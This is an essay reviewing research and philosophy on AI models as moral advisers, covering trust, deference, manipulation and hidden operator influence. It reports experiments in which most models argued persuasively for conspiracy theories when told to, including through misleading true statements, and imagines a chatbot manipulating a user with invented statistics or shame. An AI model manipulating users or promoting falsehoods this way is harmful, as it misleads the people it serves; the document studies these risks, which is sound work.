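Moral advisers can rarely point to a success rate. Surgeons can be judged by how many of their patients survive, but there is no agreed way to count how often someone has been right about abortion. People's distrust of a model's moral advice may therefore be harder to overcome than their distrust of its medical advice.

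### Trusting a machine less

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust or follow advice less because it comes from a machine. Trusting and following don't always go together, since people may follow advice from a source they say they don't trust.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) measured trust in human and AI moral advisors. In the first experiment, 1,008 people in the UK judged dilemmas such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one. They then read a recommendation, with a one-sentence justification, from either a human expert or an AI. The justifications were worded the same way for both.

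People trusted the AI less than a human adviser and were less willing to rely on it in future. They also put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. Agreeing with an adviser once made them expect to agree again, but less so when the adviser was the AI.

In Myers and Everett's studies, trust depended more on what the adviser recommended than on whether the adviser was human or AI. By a rough comparison of their reported statistics, agreement with the advice accounted for about 24% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained in dilemmas like the footbridge case, and the adviser's being human or AI accounted for about 1%. In dilemmas like the switch case, the figures were about 17% and 5%.

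People also had less trust in advisers who recommended sacrificing one person to save several, even after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. This could be a particular problem for machines, because people expect them to be utilitarian. In another experiment, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisers, and 48.5% picked the one who always favoured the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI. This expectation may be becoming more accurate, as *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

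However, in a second experiment with 1,030 people, advisers who gave the utilitarian answer, endorsing killing for the greater good, lost more trust if they were human than if they were AI. This result again controlled for participants' agreement with the advice. People may have judged the humans more harshly because they expected better of them. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisers could therefore raise options that people avoid mentioning for fear of looking callous.

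The comparison of unlabelled advisers also provides some evidence about consistency. People most trusted the adviser who always rejected the sacrifice. They trusted this adviser more than one who rejected it to save five people but accepted it to save a thousand, even though the larger number is a good reason to change one's answer. But they did not trust the consistent utilitarian significantly more than the adviser who changed.

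None of this shows whether the advice persuaded anyone. In the two experiments that labelled advisers as human or AI, people gave their own verdict before reading the advice and were not asked for a verdict again.

### Does distrust stop people from listening?

The experiments that measured both trust and moral judgment suggest that distrust of a machine adviser doesn't weaken its influence. Landes and colleagues found that people rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed the same advice about as closely from either. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy only when the advice was to act generously, and found both advisers equally untrustworthy when it was selfish.

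Distrust might still reduce a machine's influence without removing it. In the later footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people were advised either to push the stranger or not to. The gap in approval between the two groups was 43 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 57 points when the same text was attributed to a "moral advisor". If distrust of ChatGPT explains the whole difference, it reduced the advice's influence by about a quarter. Babin and Chauhan found that human advice made people more generous in economic games, which also suggests that people give less weight to advice from machines.

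Distrust of utilitarian advisers also does not reliably predict how much influence they have, since Lyu and colleagues' utilitarian model worked almost as well as their deontological one.

The premise that distrust blocks influence is therefore the weakest part of the case against machines, at least once people have read the advice. But distrust could also keep people from asking a machine for advice. Meincke and colleagues found a much stronger preference for a human expert among people who had not yet seen any advice than among those who had read both the expert's advice and GPT-4's. Part of this difference may be due to the questions, since the first group said whom they would rather hear from and the second said which advice was more useful.

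Most persuasion experiments show every participant the machine's argument, including people who would never have consulted a machine, so the results are weak evidence of how many people a model would reach if they had a choice. People who say in a survey that they prefer an expert may not have one to ask, though, and a machine has its own appeal. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) cites an OpenAI study in which over half of respondents were more comfortable sharing some things with ChatGPT than with other people.

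### Moving words from an unfeeling source

In Haidt's model, which the argument from emotion often cites, an argument works by triggering an intuition in the listener, whatever the speaker feels. The charity experiment by Lindauer and colleagues also suggests that the source need not feel anything, since a picture of a child in need raised donations. Donors presumably had to believe that the child was real. Similarly, a model's account of a refugee's journey could upset a reader who believes that the refugee exists, even if the reader is certain that the model doesn't care.

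People don't seem to find a model's moral advice cold when they don't know who wrote it. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people each read a question from an advice column with one answer by the columnist and one by ChatGPT. They found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic, balanced and complete.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with ordinary people and an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the Ethicist column and put GPT-4o ahead of the columnist,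 Appiah, on every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference.

GPT-4o was rated above a professional ethicist, but the raters were members of the public, who may miss flaws that an expert would notice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution in Scientific American because the questions in the ethicist's column are so difficult. Meincke and colleagues add that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

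Their own pilot study avoided both problems by using only columns published after GPT-4's release and including 17 academics and members of the clergy among the raters. With the authors' names hidden, people chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. The 11 experts who made this direct comparison chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but there were too few to rule out an even split.

Readers may also be responding to polished writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduates on almost every dimension, including virtue and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the writing style produced the higher ratings. Style is a less likely explanation of Meincke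 and colleagues' results, because they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. The objection also doesn't help the argument from emotion, because if good style makes people think that a machine reasons virtuously, its lack of feeling has not put them off.

People are supposed to distrust moral advice when they know a machine wrote it, so a study that hides the author's identity can't test for this distrust. When Meincke and colleagues revealed who had written what, people rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. There was no significant difference when the names were hidden. The label therefore lowered GPT-4's rating relative to Appiah's, but only slightly. Participants in the experiments by Tamura and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues also knew that a machine was arguing with them, and many changed their ratings anyway.

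Usefulness isn't the same as emotional force, and most of those experiments used brief stories about strangers. A better test of the argument from emotion would attribute the same moving appeal to a human and to a machine, then measure how people felt and whether their moral judgment changed.

### Counting moral and emotional words

Another way to study emotional force is to look at what models write. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analysed arguments from an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and human writers were about equally persuasive. The arguments concerned 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments contained more moral language than the human writers' did, both about virtues such as care and fairness and about wrongs such as harm and cheating. There was no significant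 difference in emotional content.

But its measure of emotion was crude, because a computer just added points for positive words and subtracted points for negative ones. A passage full of both horror and joy could score zero, the same as instructions for assembling a shelf. Equal scores show that the arguments had a similar balance of positive and negative words, not that they were equally moving.

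The count of moral words has a similar weakness, because an argument can mention harm and fairness without making anyone care about them. Claude used more moral language than the human writers but wasn't more persuasive overall. Its sentences were also more complex, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the moral language. The analysis does show that a model can produce plenty of moral language, and this finding doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything.

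More recent models also write as if they had feelings. Ayad and Mitra asked four of them 690 invented questions about who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. No model refused to answer, and the writing style of all four scored as warm and humanlike. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict 65% of the time and used words such as "I" and "we" in 84% of its answers. GPT-4.1 Mini used such words in only 12% of its answers but scored highest for warmth.

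This makes it risky to assume that people see today's chatbots as they saw CompNet, which participants in 2018 knew only from a short description and a picture. Ayad and Mitra go further and argue that anyone who asks a chatbot for a moral judgment is already treating it as human, since such judgments require values. This doesn't follow, because people also toss coins to settle hard choices without treating the coin as human. Ayad and Mitra also studied only the models' answers, not how readers reacted to them.

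PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment on how people judge chatbots' capacity for moral emotions. When little was at stake, people thought a warm chatbot had more of this capacity than a competent one. The competent chatbot came out ahead when the stakes were high, particularly if it recommended a utilitarian choice. So a machine's apparent capacity for feeling depends partly on how it writes, and a gushing style may backfire on serious questions. The result also complicates Myers and Everett's finding that participants distrusted advisers that made utilitarian choices.

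### Appealing to the listener's values

Moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds, is another way to stir moral feelings. Models might seem well suited to it, since they are trained on arguments from many sides and take no pride in their own.

Moral reframing has not given language models much of an advantage so far. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write political messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans, drawing on each party's beliefs without naming the party. They expected this reframing to make the messages more persuasive to people who supported that party. The 4,955 American participants read messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged.

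Overall, messages that matched the reader's party were not significantly more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 messages, with differences of slightly more than 1 point on a 100-point scale. Matched messages did clearly better than mismatched ones in two cases, by 4.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates, however, matched messages did no better than ordinary ones. The gap arose because the mismatched messages did badly, which suggests that clashing with a reader's values can reduce persuasion more than matching them increases it.

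The experiment may not have been a fair test of reframing. Participants identified the party that GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the messages may have captured each side's values poorly. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but moral reframing worked poorly for the later models Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, too.

Models seem able to compete with people without the technique. GPT-4's ordinary messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than those of professional political consultants. All these results concern political opinions, though. On a question such as whether it is wrong to lie to a dying parent, there may be fewer facts to cite, and a listener's values might matter more.

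### When the speaker has been there

The argument from emotion is most plausible on subjects where people want to hear from someone with personal experience. Suppose a man wonders whether it would be wrong to stop visiting his father, who has dementia and no longer recognises him. A woman who regretted that she stopped visiting her own father advises him to keep going. A model gives him the same advice and says that many people come to regret stopping.

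He might take the woman's words more seriously because she knows what it was like, so they are evidence of how he may feel later. She has also faced the same choice, which may make him more willing to hear her call it wrong. If a stranger without that experience said the same thing, he might reply that they have no idea what the visits are like.

The first advantage doesn't depend on the persuader having feelings. A model can pass on what people in this situation have written, and perhaps describe a wider range of reactions than one woman could. He has to trust that the accounts are real, and he has reason to worry, since models sometimes make false claims. The second advantage is harder for a model to copy. A model that claimed to have lost a father would be lying, and he might disregard its advice entirely if he realised.

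Existing comparisons provide little evidence on this, because the human advisers, who were philosophers, columnists, debaters and strangers, usually lacked the relevant experience too. Meincke and colleagues found four dilemmas on which people liked AI advice less after reading it than before. These were among the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear, whereas the others included questions about infidelity. This counts against the idea that models do worst on emotional subjects. But Appiah had also given clearer instructions on those four dilemmas, and he answered the infidelity questions as a philosopher, not as someone who had been betrayed.

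Researchers could test the role of experience by having people read the same advice about the father from a woman who had been through a similar situation, a philosopher who had not, or a model. If the woman changed more minds than the philosopher, and the philosopher did no better than the model, the model's disadvantage would be its lack of experience, which most human advisers share. If the philosopher also did better than the model, being a machine would be a separate disadvantage. Another group could read the woman's words as quoted by a model, which would show whether her experience still makes the advice more persuasive when a machine relays it.

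## Being convinced, deferring and being manipulated

Take again the man whose father has dementia, and call him Daniel. He has decided to stop visiting, but a chatbot talks him into continuing his visits. An experiment would record one changed verdict, but Daniel could have changed his mind in very different ways.

Daniel may have grasped a reason. The chatbot asks what his father is like after a visit, and Daniel realises that his father is calmer, even though he can't say who came. Daniel now sees for himself how a visit can do his father good even if he won't remember it.

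Daniel may instead have taken the chatbot's word for it. This would be moral deference, which means adopting a moral verdict because an adviser gave it rather than because of the reasons for it. In that case, Daniel reads that he should keep going, assumes the chatbot knows about these things, and goes.

Or the chatbot may have manipulated Daniel, that is, changed his verdict by bypassing or corrupting his judgment. If it invents a statistic about how soon patients die once their sons stop visiting, he reasons from a false premise. If it tells him every night that a decent son wouldn't need to ask, he may give in without reasoning.

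The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose Daniel's visits start to upset his father. If Daniel understood the point about calm, he will see that it no longer applies. If he deferred, he will have to ask the chatbot again, and if he gave in out of shame, he may keep visiting anyway.

Real cases are often mixed. Daniel could trust the chatbot about how dementia works and decide for himself what he owes his father. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who defers must let the adviser's word override their own reasons. Landes and colleagues think giving it considerable weight is enough.

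### Hard cases

Suppose visits calm people with dementia no matter who the visitor is. The chatbot tells Daniel that visits are calming, but not that a visit from a volunteer would calm them just as well. Everything it has told him is true and he reasons well from it, but he might have decided differently if he had known what it left out.

Every argument leaves things out, so omission alone can't be enough to make one manipulative. A defence lawyer gives only one side, but jurors know this and hear the prosecution too. Leaving things out becomes manipulative when the listener mistakes a one-sided case for a balanced one and the persuader relies on that mistake. If the chatbot left out the volunteers by accident, nobody manipulated Daniel, but he is no better informed than if it had left them out on purpose.

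A chatbot can also make more claims than anyone could check, as the AI persuaders did in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Daniel would have to take most of them on trust, as he does when a doctor explains a diagnosis, but he could still judge for himself what they imply about his duty. If he changes his mind just because there are so many claims, he hasn't grasped a reason, since false claims would have persuaded him equally well. The persuader is manipulating him if it piles up claims to keep him from examining any of them.

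Finally, the chatbot might give a sound argument that Daniel doesn't read. If he skips to the conclusion and accepts it, he has deferred. From the outside, this looks just like being convinced. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by removing the argument and testing whether the recommendation alone is as persuasive.

### Good advisers, bad advisers and missing reasons

Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference. If people defer to advisers they think well of, good advisers should persuade them more than bad ones. If people follow the recommendation and not the reasons, removing the reasons should make no difference.

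The first study tested whether the adviser's reputation mattered by comparing advice attributed to ChatGPT with advice attributed to a fictitious philosopher. Under one name, answers were about 13 points out of 100 more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. Under the other, the gap was about 15 points. The difference between these gaps has a margin of error of about 11 points, so one adviser could still have been much more persuasive than the other.

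The second study, which used AdviceAI, is stronger evidence. Before the chatbot gave its final advice, the researchers had it answer people's questions either sensibly or terribly. The bad version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the bad version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38.

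Everyone then read the same competent advice, and the chatbot's record made no significant difference to how much that advice influenced them. Generous and selfish advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when it came from the version with the good record and 29 points when it came from the version with the bad one. Given the margin of error, the bad record is unlikely to have reduced the advice's influence by more than about 5 points.

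People didn't seem to hold the chatbot's nonsense against it for long. After the final advice, their average rating of the bad version rose to about zero. They may have been judging the reasons it gave, whose strength doesn't depend on who gives them. They may also have deferred to any answer that looked competent.

The third study tried to separate these explanations by changing the reasons. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, and all of them received a recommendation to choose the selfish option. For the laptop, the three versions of the advice were:

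- good reasons, the same case for taking the higher price as in the earlier studies
- no reasons, just a recommendation to sell for more money and a neutral summary of the situation
- absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200

On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), the recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that good reasons moved them about 9.9 points, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points towards generosity, though the researchers had not preregistered a prediction of this effect.

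Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time. They accept a recommendation if it seems good enough and reject it if something in it is obviously wrong. On this view, most people are happy to see reasons given for a recommendation, but few read them.

### Could people have supplied the reasons themselves?

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study was too small to show that reasons add nothing. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that good reasons could have added anything from nothing to about 7 points. At the top of that range, they would have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

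A more serious objection is that the advice without reasons still contained one. It reminded people that they could sell the laptop online for $300 instead of $200, and the extra $100 is an obvious reason to do so. Someone who read the recommendation could have reconsidered the money, decided that it mattered more than they had first thought, and so changed their mind for a reason the chatbot never stated.

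The study also had no group that reread the story without a recommendation. The average first answer was 25, well towards the generous end, so some of the later movement towards selfishness could be regression to the mean or second thoughts. The absurd advice can't serve as a control, because it may have made the selfish option look indefensible and pushed people away from it.

The footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues has the same weakness. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger without giving reasons, 77% of people judged it right to push him, compared with 23% when it recommended against it, also without reasons. The figures for a "moral advisor" were 78% and 19%. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing and that advice offers an easy way out. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also treats moral advice as a mental shortcut. But the dilemma mentions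 that five lives are at stake and that the man would die, so people already had the main reasons on both sides before they read the advice.

A swing of more than 50 points after a single sentence of advice suggests that the recommendation had some influence of its own, but it could have worked by drawing attention to one side of the dilemma.

Krügel and colleagues also found signs that people justify their choice afterwards. Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, people who thought it was from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought it was from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). The text was the same, and people considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. The researchers think people made up for ChatGPT's lack of authority by persuading themselves that the advice was good. A simpler explanation is that people expect less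 of a chatbot, so the same paragraph impresses them more.

People's accounts of their own thinking don't settle the matter either. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, people who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers did not move significantly further than those of people who read no reasons.

A better test would use a reason that people couldn't guess. The chatbot could reveal that the uncle plans to resell the laptop online for $300. If adding this to the recommendation made no difference, people would probably be deferring. The researchers could then say that the uncle has changed his mind and will keep the laptop. People who had grasped the reason should move back towards their first answer, while people who had only followed the recommendation should keep their new answer.

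### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues studied how people choose between advisers when the right verdict doesn't always come with the right reasons. The 121 participants, from the US and UK, first answered a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma.

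For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party because it would show the friend that they cared. A second recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. A third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not wearing yourself out. The first chatbot matched the person's values in both verdict and reasons, the second only in verdict, and the third only in reasons.

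When people chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, 31% to the one that shared both their reasons and their verdict, and 29% to the one that shared only their verdict. Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative that still appeals to what they care about.

Another explanation for the figures is that two of the three chatbots split the vote. Those two always recommended the same option, so people who preferred it had to choose between them, while people who preferred the other option had only one chatbot to choose. Together the two got 60% of the choices, so people leaned towards the verdict that fitted their values, even though the third chatbot came first. Sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference to which of the two people chose. A fourth chatbot that shared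 neither the person's verdict nor their reasons would have made the comparison fair.

The researchers also inferred each person's preferred verdict from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who values friendship most might still think it right to stay home and prepare. People can choose an adviser without changing their minds, so the study can't show whether those who liked a chatbot's reasons would have been convinced by them.

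People were more cautious about giving the chatbots control than about consulting them. In the same situations, they declined to use any of the chatbots in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

Someone who has been manipulated may feel just as convinced as someone who has grasped a good reason. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. The average changes in belief were:

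| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored its instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

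Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap between the two columns is good evidence that the models changed beliefs. There was no group without persuasion, so the claim that persuasion was about equally strong in both directions assumes that people's beliefs would have stayed the same without it. Earlier experiments with the same method suggest that beliefs mostly do.

Participants could not tell from the conversation that a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and rated both models about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to check claims during a conversation.

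When instructed to be accurate, the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, often because it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments had only 64% of the effect of the standard model's. But accurate claims could still mislead. In the first two experiments, arguments for conspiracy theories still raised belief by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression, as the chatbot did when it left the volunteers out of its advice to Daniel.

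After the first experiment, another conversation with a model corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people had recovered their own judgment, because they had just learned that one model deceived them when a second model told them what to believe.

How far these results apply to moral beliefs is uncertain. Many moral views depend on factual beliefs, and a model that can make people believe in a secret plot could presumably also make them believe that refugees commit most of a city's crimes. That belief could change their view of what the city owes refugees without changing their values. Requiring models to make only accurate claims would help prevent this.

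Accuracy would help less with disagreements about values. The researchers' fact-checking classified 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so accurate evidence mostly pointed one way. Fact-checking can't settle whether a city owes more to its own poor than to strangers, and a model could argue for either answer using only accurate claims. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, and people with a strong moral conviction would probably be harder to persuade.

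Changes in belief also did not always produce similar changes in public behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Talking to a model that argued against the theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Claude and Grok each raised belief by more than 20 points when they argued for the theories, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

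### Moral testimony

Most people would take a pharmacist's word about the right dose of a medicine. Many philosophers find it odd to take her word that eating meat is wrong, without thinking about it any further, even if she is right. Sarah McGrath discussed this in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later turned it into a challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks:

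1. If moral realism is true, there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such, since people can learn facts from each other.
2. There is something wrong with moral deference.
3. So moral realism is false.

A realist can reject the first step by finding another fault with deference. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several possible faults, including that deference damages a person's character and that people should use their own moral understanding instead. On her account, moral understanding consists of the abilities to give moral explanations, follow other people's and draw conclusions from them. If the chatbot just tells Daniel that he should keep visiting, he may know the right answer but be unable to explain it to his sister or apply it when an aunt falls ill.

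According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, these abilities do not account for the importance of first-hand experience. Daniel may learn something by sitting with his father that no explanation would have taught him.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives another explanation of why moral deference seems odd, which is that people are usually suspicious of deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than they are. If this explanation is right, deferring to a moral adviser who really did know better would be no stranger than deferring to a pharmacist, who knows more about medicines than her customers do.

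The second step is also open to doubt. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that an adviser's word gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but points out that something can fall short of an ideal without being bad. If Daniel ignores reliable advice and abandons his father, he won't understand any more than before. He could also follow the advice first and work out the reasons later. *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (Lillehammer 2014) goes further, arguing that moral testimony poses no distinctive puzzle.

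Defenders of deference usually have a reliable adviser in mind, but nobody knows how reliable chatbots are on moral questions. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to a language model is particularly inappropriate because it produces likely text without caring about truth. But thermometers don't care about truth either, and people are right to rely on them because they can check one against another, which they can't do with moral advice.

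People in the second study had some evidence about reliability, because half of the chatbots had just been recommending potted plants. If they were deferring, they ignored that evidence, and even philosophers who approve of moral deference would object to that.

### Advisers and questioners

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would tell people what their own values require. For example, if someone who cares about the environment doesn't know which bin to put a paper cup in, the adviser would find out what the cup is made of and where the rubbish goes. It could also ask people about their values, remember the answers and rank their options.

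The idea comes from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every nonmoral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The software would copy the last three qualities but leave the choice of principles to the user. It would therefore give advice of the form "if these are your principles, you should do this". A user who follows its advice about the cup defers to it on facts and calculations, and few philosophers object to that kind of deference. Chatbots like AdviceAI instead recommend an option without first asking what the user values.

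One objection is that such an adviser would serve a cruel person as well as a kind one. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that a panel of experts could set limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that these limits would sometimes rule out the right answer, for instance when stealing would save someone from starvation, but think such cases are rare. The limits would also bring back some moral deference, since users would have to accept the panel's judgment.

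The adviser might also say things that people find hard to accept, such as telling a committed utilitarian to give half of their income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as an advantage because the user would have to reconsider, and might settle on giving a third or decide that they aren't a utilitarian after all. This assumes that users argue with the advice. The experiments partly support that assumption, since people did reject absurd reasons, but they also give some reason to doubt it, since people may have accepted any reason that seemed good enough.

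Another difficulty is that people's values change, and people often can't state them. Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues accepted this criticism of earlier proposals, including their own, in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024). Even an adviser that always gave the right answer might not make its users any better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that using AI to act as if you had some special intelligence is easier than becoming more intelligent yourself.

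Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would avoid this problem by helping people reason. According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, the assistant would have no ethical view of its own, but would ask questions, provide information and point out where an argument fails. Lara (2021) developed the idea into a chatbot called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, and argued that it would respect people's autonomy better than earlier designs. It might ask Daniel what he thinks visits are for, and whether he would stop visiting a friend in a coma, rather than tell him to visit his father.

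But questions can also push people towards an answer. Teng and colleagues' chatbot relied mainly on questions and comparisons, and it probably changed people's ratings. A chatbot may push people even when it has no agenda. Rahman and colleagues told their model not to argue for any value, but people who talked to it still gave more weight to personal interests.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object that proposals for moral machines tend to ignore that people improve morally by discussing morality with each other. Their main target is machines that would give people the right answers, but the objection also raises a question about the Socratic assistant, since Daniel's sister could question him too and, unlike the assistant, would have to live with what he decided.

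Hills's account suggests a way to compare the two designs. People would use one of them, explain their verdict to someone who disagrees, and then judge a new case in which the original reason no longer applies. Those who used the Socratic assistant should do better, but only if they were willing to answer its questions. Someone in a hurry could close it and ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

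## Hidden moral influence in ordinary use

Participants in the experiments knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers knew what each chatbot was arguing for. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home usually doesn't know who shaped its answers or why.

Companies that build products on someone else's language model, known as operators, give the model instructions that users don't normally see. Suppose a nurse called Priya suspects that a colleague is stealing painkillers and asks her hospital's wellbeing app whether to report him. It tells her that loyalty matters and that she should talk to him first. The hospital may have asked for an app that discourages formal complaints, and Priya wouldn't normally see an instruction to do so.

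There may also be no such instruction, and Priya would still read the same words. The developer may have trained the model to calm quarrels without thinking about whistleblowers, or the model may have picked up the slant from its training text without anyone choosing it.

Even a weak slant could matter if enough people were exposed to it. If 100 million people used a model and 1% of them came to think worse of whistleblowers, a million people would have changed their view, possibly without noticing. Human advisers have slants too, but advice from a strict friend and a lenient one partly cancels out, whereas one model's answers may all lean the same way. The whistleblower example assumes that a model influences people slightly in ordinary use, which is harder to show than an effect in a laboratory.

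### Passing on principles

Developers give models moral principles to make them behave well. Lyu and colleagues worry that users will absorb those principles, which they call covert moral engineering.

1. A model that follows a moral principle also explains and justifies its answers in conversation.
2. People who keep hearing the same principle move towards it.
3. This changes how they judge other matters, including public policy.
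4. So whoever chooses a model's principles also shapes the morality of its users, who had no say in the choice.

The experiments support step 2 much better than the other steps. They used two models built on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so an operator could do the same. But participants discussed 20 dilemmas in a row with a model designed to argue from one moral theory, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way.

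Step 1 is doubtful for ordinary chatbots, because a principle can govern what a model does but seldom come up in what it writes. For example, most users will never ask a chatbot to help forge a signature, and a chatbot trained never to do so can refuse without lecturing them on honesty. The evidence for step 3 is the mediation analysis of policy views, which is weak for the reasons given earlier.

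One reply to Lyu and colleagues is that no model can be free of values, so the only choice is which values it has. Priya's app has to respond to her somehow. If it recommends reporting the colleague, it takes a side. If it lists considerations, it has to decide where to rank the patients' safety. If it declines to answer, it suggests that the matter is a personal preference, which many nurses would dispute. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is consistent with this reply, since a model told not to argue for any value still changed what people weighed.

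Leaving values to the user is itself a moral position. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants should treat values as something each person must discover for themselves. Someone who believes God has revealed what is right would not accept that description of morality.

The reply succeeds against the demand for a neutral model, but it doesn't excuse a hidden slant. A newspaper can't avoid having a point of view either, but its readers can find out who owns it and buy a different one.

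### Rules about persuasion

Developers have written documents that describe some of the behavior they want from their models. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often uses examples generated from these documents, so their wording can directly affect how a model behaves.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and it counts selective emphasis as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids manipulation and asks the model to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself by default. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Operators can change many of Claude's defaults, but they may not have it manipulate users against those users' interests.

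This kind of reticence is easiest to apply to public controversies such as abortion. It is harder to apply with Priya, who has asked a direct question about her own life and would find a refusal useless.

Other rules apply to the people who use the models. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usage policies restrict disinformation and fake online engagement, and require people to disclose when messages come from an automated system. The EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. A hospital app that quietly favours loyalty probably falls well short of the Act's threshold.

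Models don't always follow the spirit of such rules when an operator instructs them otherwise. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote conspiracy theories, most complied. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can build in some resistance, at least to instructions to assert falsehoods. That resistance may not extend to a one-sided case for loyalty, which can be made without any false statements.

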